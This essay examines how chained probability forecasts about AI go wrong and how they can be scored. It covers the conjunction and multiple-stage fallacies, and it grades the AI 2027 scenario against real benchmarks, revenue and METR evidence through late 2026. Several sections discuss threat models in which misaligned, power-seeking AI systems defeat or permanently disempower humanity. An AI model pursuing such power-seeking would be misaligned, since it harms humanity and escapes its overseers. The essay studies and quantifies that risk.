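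A story in which nothing goes wrong can be the most likely single story even when something will probably go wrong. A comment on Harms's essay imagines a 20% chance that AI development meets no obstacle and a 10% chance for each of several different obstacles. The smooth story is then more likely than any other, but there is an 80% chance that something goes wrong. Anyone who reads the most likely story as a forecast of the overall pace will therefore tend to expect progress too soon. Harms expected people to look back on AI 2027 and judge it too fast because it had left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

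A scenario can be worth writing when its joint probability is too low to treat it as a prediction of everything in it. Fire drills are useful even though the exact fire they assume is unlikely. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023, and continued in the same way. This follows the chain rule, since each year is conditional on the years before it. He argued that most authors start with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, while real events run forward. He also argued that writing out a concrete case can show that an idea is more or less plausible than it seemed.

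A chained prediction can be informative even when details are wrong. Astral Codex Ten said that Kokotajlo's story, written before ChatGPT existed, could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years that followed. The blog's author later worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, so this is a friendly assessment, and it doesn't include a score.

Scenarios can also test plans. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals don't hold up when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Lifland told AXRP that this had happened with one of AI 2027's two endings. The team wanted an ending in which people bring AI under control even if that takes longer than a two- or three-month pause. They couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because it required geopolitical assumptions they found hard to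 believe. Such a difficulty is useful to know about even if the rest of the story has almost no chance of coming true. But it is evidence about what the team could imagine, and someone with more experience of diplomacy might have written a plausible version.

### What authors should publish

To make a scenario scorable, its authors should choose the few stages that matter, write a resolution rule for each, and label everything else as illustration. For the robot chain, Forecaster 1 could then publish a table like this one, which assumes that stage 3 depends only on stage 2.

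| Stage | Deadline | Probability if the previous stage was on time | Probability if it was not | Median gap after the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A million humanoid robots at work | End of 2028 | 60% (no previous stage) | | |
| 2. Robots run a robot factory | End of 2030 | 70% | 20% | 20 months |
| 3. Robots build a chip factory | End of 2032 | 50% | 5% | 30 months |

These numbers give a 21% chance that every stage is on time, a 50% chance of stage 2 by any route, and a 27.5% chance of stage 3 by any route. A file of simulated futures would add the full range of dates. If authors disagree, each should publish a separate table, because a compromise story may not match what any of them believes.

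Authors should also say whether the story or the table takes precedence when they differ. AI 2027 came with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines and the speed of later progress. Lifland said the team could easily adjust the story's computing figures, but that moving its main events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. The timeline forecasts mostly explained the authors' reasoning and did not set the story's exact dates. A grader who took the dates from the story would therefore score something slightly different from what the authors believed when they published it.

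## Why do people misjudge the probability of a chain?

Forecasters who apply the chain rule get the joint probability wrong only if they put the wrong numbers into it. Splitting an event into many stages can make almost anything look unlikely. People who never multiply tend to make a different mistake. They may think a detailed story is more likely than its ending alone.

### When detail makes a story more believable

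Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, bright and outspoken, had studied philosophy, and cared about social justice. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

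The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore told another group that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, but 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped more, with 36% making the mistake among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

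Linda's description fits a feminist, so the extra detail makes her easier to picture. A plausible cause can have the same effect in a forecast. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two averages cannot both be right.

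Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be given its cause than how likely both are. The higher conditional probability then raises their estimate of both happening. In the earlier robot example, a reader might ask whether a million humanoid robots would lead to a robot-run factory, settle on 70%, and forget the 40% chance that the million robots don't arrive on time.

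### When more stages make an event look impossible

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that Silver's numbers now implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky called this way of arriving at a very low probability the multiple-stage fallacy, and blamed it on three faults.

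One reason is that people use unconditional probabilities for the later stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured those stages as they looked in August, rather than in a world where Trump had already won the early ones. Suppose a candidate must win six stages, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that his support is solid and a 90% chance that it is fragile. With solid support, the candidate has a 90% chance at each stage, and with fragile support, 40%. His chance of winning the first stage is therefore 45%. Raising 45% to the sixth power gives 0.8%, but his chance of winning all six stages is 5.7%, because a candidate who keeps winning probably has solid support. After four wins, his chance of winning the last two is 64%, not the 20% given by multiplying 45% by 45%. Yudkowsky added that even people who understand this rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprise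 changes their minds less than seeing one.

People also avoid extreme probabilities. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster had to give Trump about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and about an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Yudkowsky remarked that such figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. Small amounts of caution at each stage compound quickly. Ten stages that are each 95% likely have a joint probability of 60%, but a forecaster who gives each one 80% gets 11%.

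The remaining mistake is leaving out other routes to the outcome, so that the product covers only one of them. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case.

Trump's nomination is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because 2% events sometimes happen, and by March traders knew the size of Trump's victories as well as how many stages he had passed. Silver's own later forecasts are stronger evidence. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes him as giving Trump 5% in September and 12 to 13% in early January. No state had voted by then, so four of the six stages remained. Capping each at 50% would have given Trump at most a 6% chance, so Silver had stopped believing his own chain. Afterward, in a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he said 2% or 5% had been too low and 10 or 15% would have been appropriate.

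### Is it really a fallacy?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so a critic has to show which input is wrong. The blogger Jeff Kaufman argued roughly this after Yudkowsky attacked his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. He said he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had considered other routes and found them much less likely. He also wanted more examples of how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. That request is fair, because Yudkowsky offered striking cases but no record of how often such estimates turn out too low.

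However, a comment on the exchange shows how hard proper conditioning is. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman would have needed to revise his estimates for nearly all of his roughly 30 steps after each such surprise.

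The best defence of multiplying the probabilities of each step is that the alternatives have problems too. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that squeezing an argument into a few premises, or guessing the final probability directly, can hide how many things have to go right. Some outcomes really do require many steps, so a low product alone doesn't prove that the estimate contains errors. Forecasters can use the multiple-stage fallacy as a list of places to look for them.

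### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. They also make plans and understand what power over people would allow them to do.

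Carlsmith later published the estimates of 12 reviewers. Ten of them gave a separate figure for each of the first five premises, and the table shows their range. The last column gives the medians from superforecasters whom Good Judgment recruited to assess the same argument in 2023. Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
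|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
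| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% (nine reviewers) | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 1% |

Carlsmith anticipated the main objections, warning that people may treat the premises as less closely related than they are, and that each added premise may push the total down. He also called his 5% a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. His estimate ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and by May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%.

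Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, was one of the reviewers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the three premises of the shorter version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought this was probably still too low, partly because he had not fully corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy. But Soares and Carlsmith used the same three premises, so the number of stages can't explain the gap between their estimates of 77% and 5%. They disagree about what would happen, most of all about whether misaligned systems would succeed in taking power.

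Reviewers who thought safe systems would be hard to build (premise 3) also tended to think that power-seeking systems would succeed (premise 5). The correlation between these two answers was 0.81 for the ten reviewers (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and 0.68 without the most extreme reviewer. This doesn't show that any individual reviewer made a mistake, and with so few people, the exact figures mean little.

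The correlation does matter to a reader who can't decide which reviewer to believe. The ten reviewers give premise 5 an average probability of 55%. But if the first four premises came true, that would be evidence for the reviewers who had expected them to, and a reader who began by trusting all ten equally should then give premise 5 about 74%. For the same reason, multiplying the reviewers' average answers for the first five premises gives 6.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the results gives 10.9%.

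The superforecasters' six medians also multiply to less than their median overall estimate, 0.2% compared with 1%. The use of medians may explain some of this gap, since medians need not multiply to the median of the products. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. Medians can't explain his gap, because all the numbers are his own. He was one of the reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern.

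Only premises 1 and 2 can be checked so far, and both look much more likely to be true than Carlsmith thought. OpenAI's research agents, and its plan to build a full automated researcher next, are evidence for both. Neither premise has formally resolved because, as Carlsmith said, he did not write them precisely enough for a prediction market. If both count as true, his other four probabilities multiply to 10%.

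Even that figure assumes that the early arrival of such systems doesn't affect the later premises. One reason Carlsmith gave for putting premise 3 as low as 40% was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety. That reason is much weaker if the systems arrive decades before 2070. Premises 4 and 5 have not come true yet, but this is only slight evidence that they will fail, because more than 40 years remain before the deadline.

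### Ten stages before 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45%. They set a demanding standard for transformative AGI, which had to be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and be in use on a large scale.

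| Stage, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
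| 7. AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| 8. War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| 9. Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| 10. Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and replied in advance to two objections. The first was that they had ignored other routes to transformative AI. They answered that their stages were general enough to cover almost any route, though they did assume that the AI would run on conventional chips, and defended that assumption at length. The second was that they had used unconditional probabilities. They answered that several figures would have been quite different without the conditions. For example, they expected a world close to transformative AI to build chip factories and power plants far faster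 than today's world does.

Conditioning also lowered some of their estimates. They thought a country that saw a rival about to achieve AGI would be more likely to start a war, and that frightened voters would demand regulation. Correcting for the links between stages doesn't always raise a joint probability, although critics of the method often write as if it does.

Those two replies don't address people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities, the bias to which a ten-stage chain is most vulnerable. Over ten stages, a joint probability of 0.4% corresponds to a geometric mean of 58% per stage, and a joint probability of 10% corresponds to 79%. Moderate disagreements at each stage can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the final probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a result above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities at each stage, but Yudkowsky's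 point about the convention was that correct probabilities can sound unreasonable in advance.

The five "derailment" stages raise another difficulty, because the effect of a war or a depression depends on when the other stages happen. If cheap, capable AI arrives in 2033, a war in 2040 comes too late to stop it. Worlds that pass the first five stages by 2043 include many that pass them early and so are exposed to these dangers for less time. The probabilities for the derailment stages should therefore account for both early success and the tensions it might cause.

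Sanders listed high finishes in several forecasting tournaments, including 15th among about 10,000 entrants in a technology tournament, although most entrants did not stay active. Allyn-Feuer listed successful public predictions, such as a warning about the new coronavirus in January 2020, and said that others had turned out less well. Sanders's record is better evidence of skill because tournaments also count misses. But neither record tests conditional probabilities about AI 20 years ahead.

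None of the ten stages has reached its deadline. The first two have seen the clearest progress, since AI systems have mastered much of mathematics and programming far faster than a person could. If a grader counts both as passed, the probabilities of the other eight multiply to 1.7%. The forecast is then in the same position as Silver's after four stages, and anyone who now thinks 1.7% is too low has to say which of the remaining figures should change. Stage 3 is the obvious candidate, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were very unsure how much computing power AGI would need, and rapid success with today's chips suggests that it may need less than they feared. Stage 5 would then be easier too, because AGI would require fewer chips and power plants.

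OpenAI's figures for its research agents cannot settle stage 3, which depends on the cost of doing work equivalent to an hour of human labour. The robot stage is still the least tested of the technical stages.

Progress since 2023 is only weak evidence about derailment. If the 30% risk of derailment by war were spread evenly over the period to 2043, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the chance of avoiding it from 70% to only about 75%. The increase would be even smaller if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that the danger grows as AGI approaches.

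### Chains that make disaster look likely

More recently, people disputed an estimate by a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog even though he said he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. He used five stages to estimate the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI. He gave 90% to someone building superintelligent agents, 30% to ordinary training failing to align them, 30% to better methods failing too, 40% to humanity not shutting them down after a near miss, and 80% to their being able to defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that his conditioning addressed it. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply the probabilities.

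Harms, who works at the same institute as Soares, accepted that reasoning in stages can be useful but accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three faults. He objected particularly to taking an "outside view" of each stage, which means relying on general uncertainty rather than on the specific situation that the earlier stages describe. This pulls every figure toward the middle. Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the chain left out, such as people deliberately misusing an obedient AI. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated that risk at 8%, about three times the 2.6% he got from his chain. The 2.6% therefore covers only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

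The same technique can produce alarming numbers. Harms imagines someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Giving each year a cautious-sounding 99% chance of survival implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. Because each stage here is a year that humanity survives, setting the probabilities too low out of caution exaggerates the danger.

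Listing alternative routes to disaster has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster names six unrelated routes and gives each a 10% chance because 2% sounds complacent. The chance that at least one happens is then 47%. If 2% was right for each, it should be 11%. Overestimating many small chances makes the outcome look too likely, though leaving out routes has the opposite effect.

A forecaster can check a chain by estimating the steps to catastrophe and, on another day, the steps to safety. If the two totals don't add up to 100%, at least one input is wrong. Carlsmith wrote a positive version of his argument and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but he had deliberately kept the numbers consistent, so the agreement between the two versions is not evidence that they were right.

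### How scores could expose each error

A grader can detect the conjunction fallacy before anything resolves by asking separately for the probability of a whole story and of its ending. Anyone who gives the story a higher probability than the ending is certain to score worse than they could have. Suppose someone says 30% for an invasion and a diplomatic break, but 20% for a break with or without an invasion. Answering 25% to both questions would have earned a better total Brier score in every case: 0.125 instead of 0.13 if there is no break, 0.625 instead of 0.73 if there is a break without an invasion, and 1.125 instead of 1.13 if both happen.

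A grader can find errors in conditional probabilities only by checking results. The grader collects many chains, keeps those whose earlier stages came true, and compares the stated probability of the next stage with how often it happened. For example, if a forecaster made 200 three-stage forecasts and always gave each stage 50%, the grader would take the chains whose first stage came true and check whether the second stage happened in about half of them.

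| Stage | Stated probability | Chains that got this far | Stage happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 70 | 56 | 80% |

The forecaster expected 25 complete chains and got 56. The first stage was well calibrated and the error grew with each later stage, which suggests that the forecaster did not raise the later probabilities enough when assuming that earlier stages had succeeded. A forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities makes errors at the first stage too. For example, events given 80% might happen 95% of the time, and events given 20% only 5% of the time. If the forecaster has left out alternative routes to the final outcome, every stage can be well calibrated while the outcome still happens more often than the product of the stage probabilities implies, because it also happens in some cases where a stage failed.

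Too few chains of predictions about AI have resolved so far for this test, so a grader would have to use chains about elections, drug trials or legislation. Even then, few chains would get far enough to test the later stages.

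## How has the AI 2027 scenario held up, stage by stage?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a chained forecast whose early dates have passed, and its authors have graded it twice. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next, so the later dates depend on how much the earlier systems help.

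| Date in the scenario | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear, but they are unreliable and few people use them |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds record data centres and trains an AI that is especially good at AI research |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more computing power) 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research and pool its computing power |
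| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and the market for junior programmers is in turmoil |
| January 2027 | AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: the same for every cognitive task in AI research |
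| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

The last two dates come from the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain does not slow down.

### Behind the story, ahead of the median

The scenario ran faster than its authors' median forecasts because they set it in the year they thought most likely. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario reaches that stage just under two years after April 2025, while mid-2030 is more than five years after April 2025. If Lifland's median had been exactly right, progress up to that stage would have averaged about 37% of the scenario's pace.

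Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace counts against the story, but if it continued, the superhuman coder would still arrive years before Lifland's median date. Critics who say that AI is behind AI 2027 may be right, but that doesn't show that it is behind what the authors expected. The early pace doesn't show that Lifland's median was too late either, because a forecaster can expect events to stay close to the scenario through 2026 and then fall well behind it. Nobody should have expected such a detailed story to come true in full.

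### How the pace multiplier works

A pace multiplier divides the time the scenario took to reach some level by the time it took in reality. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later. OpenAI's valuation reached that level in October, after about six months. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives a multiplier of roughly 0.4.

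To project later stages, the authors count from April 2025, which they write as 2025.25, and divide the scenario's timetable by the multiplier. In August 2026 they used 75%:

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 = 2027.58

That is about the start of August 2027, which the authors call mid-2027. The arithmetic is right, but the date is for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. It is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. OpenBrain has one in January 2027, two months before the superhuman coder. The same formula gives these dates for the other stages:

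| Stage | Scenario | At 90% | At 75% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | January 2027 | March 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | November 2028 | June 2029 |

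The starting date matters because the formula stretches the whole period since publication, including the part that has already passed. At a 75% pace, events in mid-August 2026 had only reached the point that the scenario set for mid-April, four months earlier.

### The first grades, February 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For revenue and valuation, it treated OpenAI as the nearest real equivalent of OpenBrain.

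| Indicator | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue (the latest month's times 12), end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Coding time horizon | Two versions of the trajectory | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Steep growth | Mostly on pace, but the largest training run may not have grown |
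| Speedup of AI software research | Already noticeable in 2025 | Behind |

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the category average because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would give that subject 47% of the weight instead of the 20% it gets as one of five equal categories. This is a sensible reason, since computing power is an input and the scenario is mainly about what AI can do. But the choice of average moves the estimated date of an automated coder by more than half a year, and at 84% the formula gives spring 2027.

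The grade for SWE-bench depends on the starting score. The AI Futures Project counted from 72%, so the best AI systems had gained only 2.5 of the 13 points it expected, or 19%. A commenter on an outside assessment pointed out that the highest score on the benchmark's own website was 65.4% when the scenario appeared. Counting from there, the systems had gained 9.1 of 19.6 points, or 46%, which is still well short of the prediction.

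The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The graph first published with the scenario contained an error that made the curve rise too quickly. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. A grader of public predictions should use the graph that readers saw, and so record a miss. The corrected curve is the better guide to when a superhuman coder will arrive, although the team chose it after seeing most of the year's results.

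The team also went through the scenario's text sentence by sentence and judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, agents appeared but struggled to find many users outside programming. The team conceded that its account of how companies train AI had been an easy prediction, because it was already true in April 2025. One clear error was OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its competitors. The team put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

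### The second grades, August 2026

In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* saying that the pace now looked more like 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a fuller regrading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the indicators and the method of averaging. They used 75% for their projection.

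The rise from 65% to 75% does not by itself show that progress sped up, because the set of predictions changed. The AI Futures Project removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget, for lack of data. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but a track record needs all of them, so the February misses should still count whatever the newer indicators show.

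How much AI speeds up AI research is the indicator closest to the scenario's central idea, and also the hardest to grade. After publication, the scenario's authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025. Suppose they had originally expected the speedup to grow from 1.3 to 1.5 times, but now believe it grew from 1.1 to 1.3. The speedup grew by the predicted amount but only reached the level where the scenario began, so the pace measured from the original starting point is zero. The authors acknowledge that the "pace" framing is awkward here, but still count the shortfall against themselves. They are right to do so, because the later stages depend on the level of the speedup.

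Their largest error was about public concern. The survey they had chosen as an indicator showed no increase, although they thought AI had become much more prominent in public life. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. Perhaps they should have, but fixed criteria exist to prevent forecasters from grading themselves generously by changing the measure after a miss. The prediction belongs in the track record, but it has little place in a formula for estimating when an automated coder will arrive, because public worry does not make AI improve faster.

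The mid-2026 stage, "China Wakes Up", also seems to have been wrong. The authors said they would probably have heard if the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority. Their estimates of China's models and computing power held up better. They had put the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and one later analysis found a gap of about seven months. Their estimate that China had 12% of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable to them. But they doubted that the leading American companies had reached the level of security the scenario gives OpenBrain by this point.

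### How outside readers graded it

The authors chose the indicators, estimated the ones that nobody can observe directly, and graded the results. They also published a spreadsheet of the estimates and reported their own errors. Outside readers have graded the scenario both more generously and more harshly than the authors did, mostly for the stages set in 2025.

In August 2025, the pseudonymous forum user tdko judged in *tdko's Shortform* that the scenario was already failing. SWE-bench scores were about ten points below the scenario's forecast. OpenAI's new GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. That was a fair reading of the published graph, but part of the shortfall came from the graph's curve being drawn incorrectly.

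The most favourable assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), came two months later and concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September, "weeks, not months" late. The scenario had agents scoring 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September, and another system scored 70% a few days later. But both scores were on a revised version of the test. One older model gained about eight points when the test changed and another lost seven, so it is hard to say whether the revision made the target easier.

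These predictions were made only four or five months ahead, so a delay of a few weeks is a sizeable fraction of the lead time. A result that arrived on 29 September took almost six months. If the predicted "August" means the first of the month, the pace is about 0.68, and if it means the last day, it is about 0.84. Readers who replied to the assessment disagreed about how to judge an error of this size. One calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by two points a month rather than the predicted three, a pace of 0.67, even using scores from systems allowed to make many attempts at each problem and submit the best. Another thought that even a hardened sceptic would not have predicted a much larger error for such near dates.

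Other readers' estimates were close to the authors' own. *sorenj's Shortform* fitted a curve to the time horizons measured since Claude 3 Opus and found them still close to the scenario's schedule. A reader of the February grading who had assessed the scenario some months earlier said he would have guessed 75 to 80%. This rough agreement makes it unlikely that the authors graded themselves much too generously, but it is weaker support than several independent studies would be, because nearly everyone relied on the same few benchmarks.

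A better test would compare AI 2027 with a rival forecast. Its authors say the scenario up to the end of 2026 rests largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Someone who expected those trends to hold, but no runaway acceleration in 2027, would have made similar predictions for 2025. One sceptical commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* held roughly that view, and expected to disagree with the scenario only from January 2027, when OpenBrain's AI becomes able to carry on research with little human input. The scenario's good grades for 2025 are therefore only weak evidence that its forecast is better than his.

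### How the authors' own dates have moved

The authors have revised their forecasts several times since publication, in both directions. In July 2025 they changed their forecasting model, which pushed its median back by a year and a half. They released a rebuilt model in December. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the rebuilt model's improvements lengthened their timelines by roughly three to five years compared with the April version. They then moved their dates earlier again.

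| Median date for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project based the April change partly on the February grading, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If events kept to 65% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in 2028. The team also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies, who were still predicting early automation.

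By August, Kokotajlo was using the pace multiplier as one of four methods. The other three extended trends in revenue, time horizons and the speedup of programmers. He was struck that all four gave similar dates, and moved his forecast a month earlier because of the multiplier. But the multiplier is built partly from revenue, time horizons and the speedup of research, so the four methods would tend to agree even if they were wrong. Lifland had the same grades but kept a median about two and a half years later than the multiplier's date. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder arrives before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070.

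### The evidence of November 2026

By 18 November 2026 the AI Futures Project had not published another full grading, but it had used new evidence from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to reassess the indicator on which the rest of the scenario depends. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff.

The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) says that METR used an index combining the results of Anthropic's models on many tests. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR estimated that the new rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

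In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these figures into a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI alone. They took 80% of the 0.9 increase in the speed of progress, which is about 0.7, and added it to the original speed of 1. They put this speedup five months ahead of AI 2027.

A cruder conversion gives a smaller lead, about two months. In the scenario, better algorithms supply about half of all progress, so tripling their pace only doubles the overall pace. By that rule, an overall speedup of 1.7 means algorithmic progress is 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, which falls between the scenario's figures of 1.9 for the end of 2026 and 3 for January 2027.

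The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters more than the choice of conversion. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in both cases, 1.3 times matches the scenario's early 2026, more than half a year behind schedule, and 3 times matches about March 2027, some months ahead. METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The estimate does not replace the 75%, because it covers a single company, while the August grading used a wider set of indicators.

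If the 1.7 is right, the forecasters' newer model did badly, this time by predicting progress that was too slow rather than too fast. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November, which is a log score of −3.2 or worse. In August, Lifland had written that his original median of 2030 for the superhuman coder looked more accurate than the earlier model's December 2028. In November, he and his colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher, a later stage, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

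Others moved in the same direction but disagreed about how far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to one report, and that many of them were correcting views they should have changed months earlier.

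### Can one ratio date the later stages?

Projecting the whole scenario from one multiplier assumes that whatever slowed the early stages will slow the later ones by the same proportion. AI 2027 gives a reason to doubt this. After 2026, its dates depend less on existing trends and more on AI speeding up its own development.

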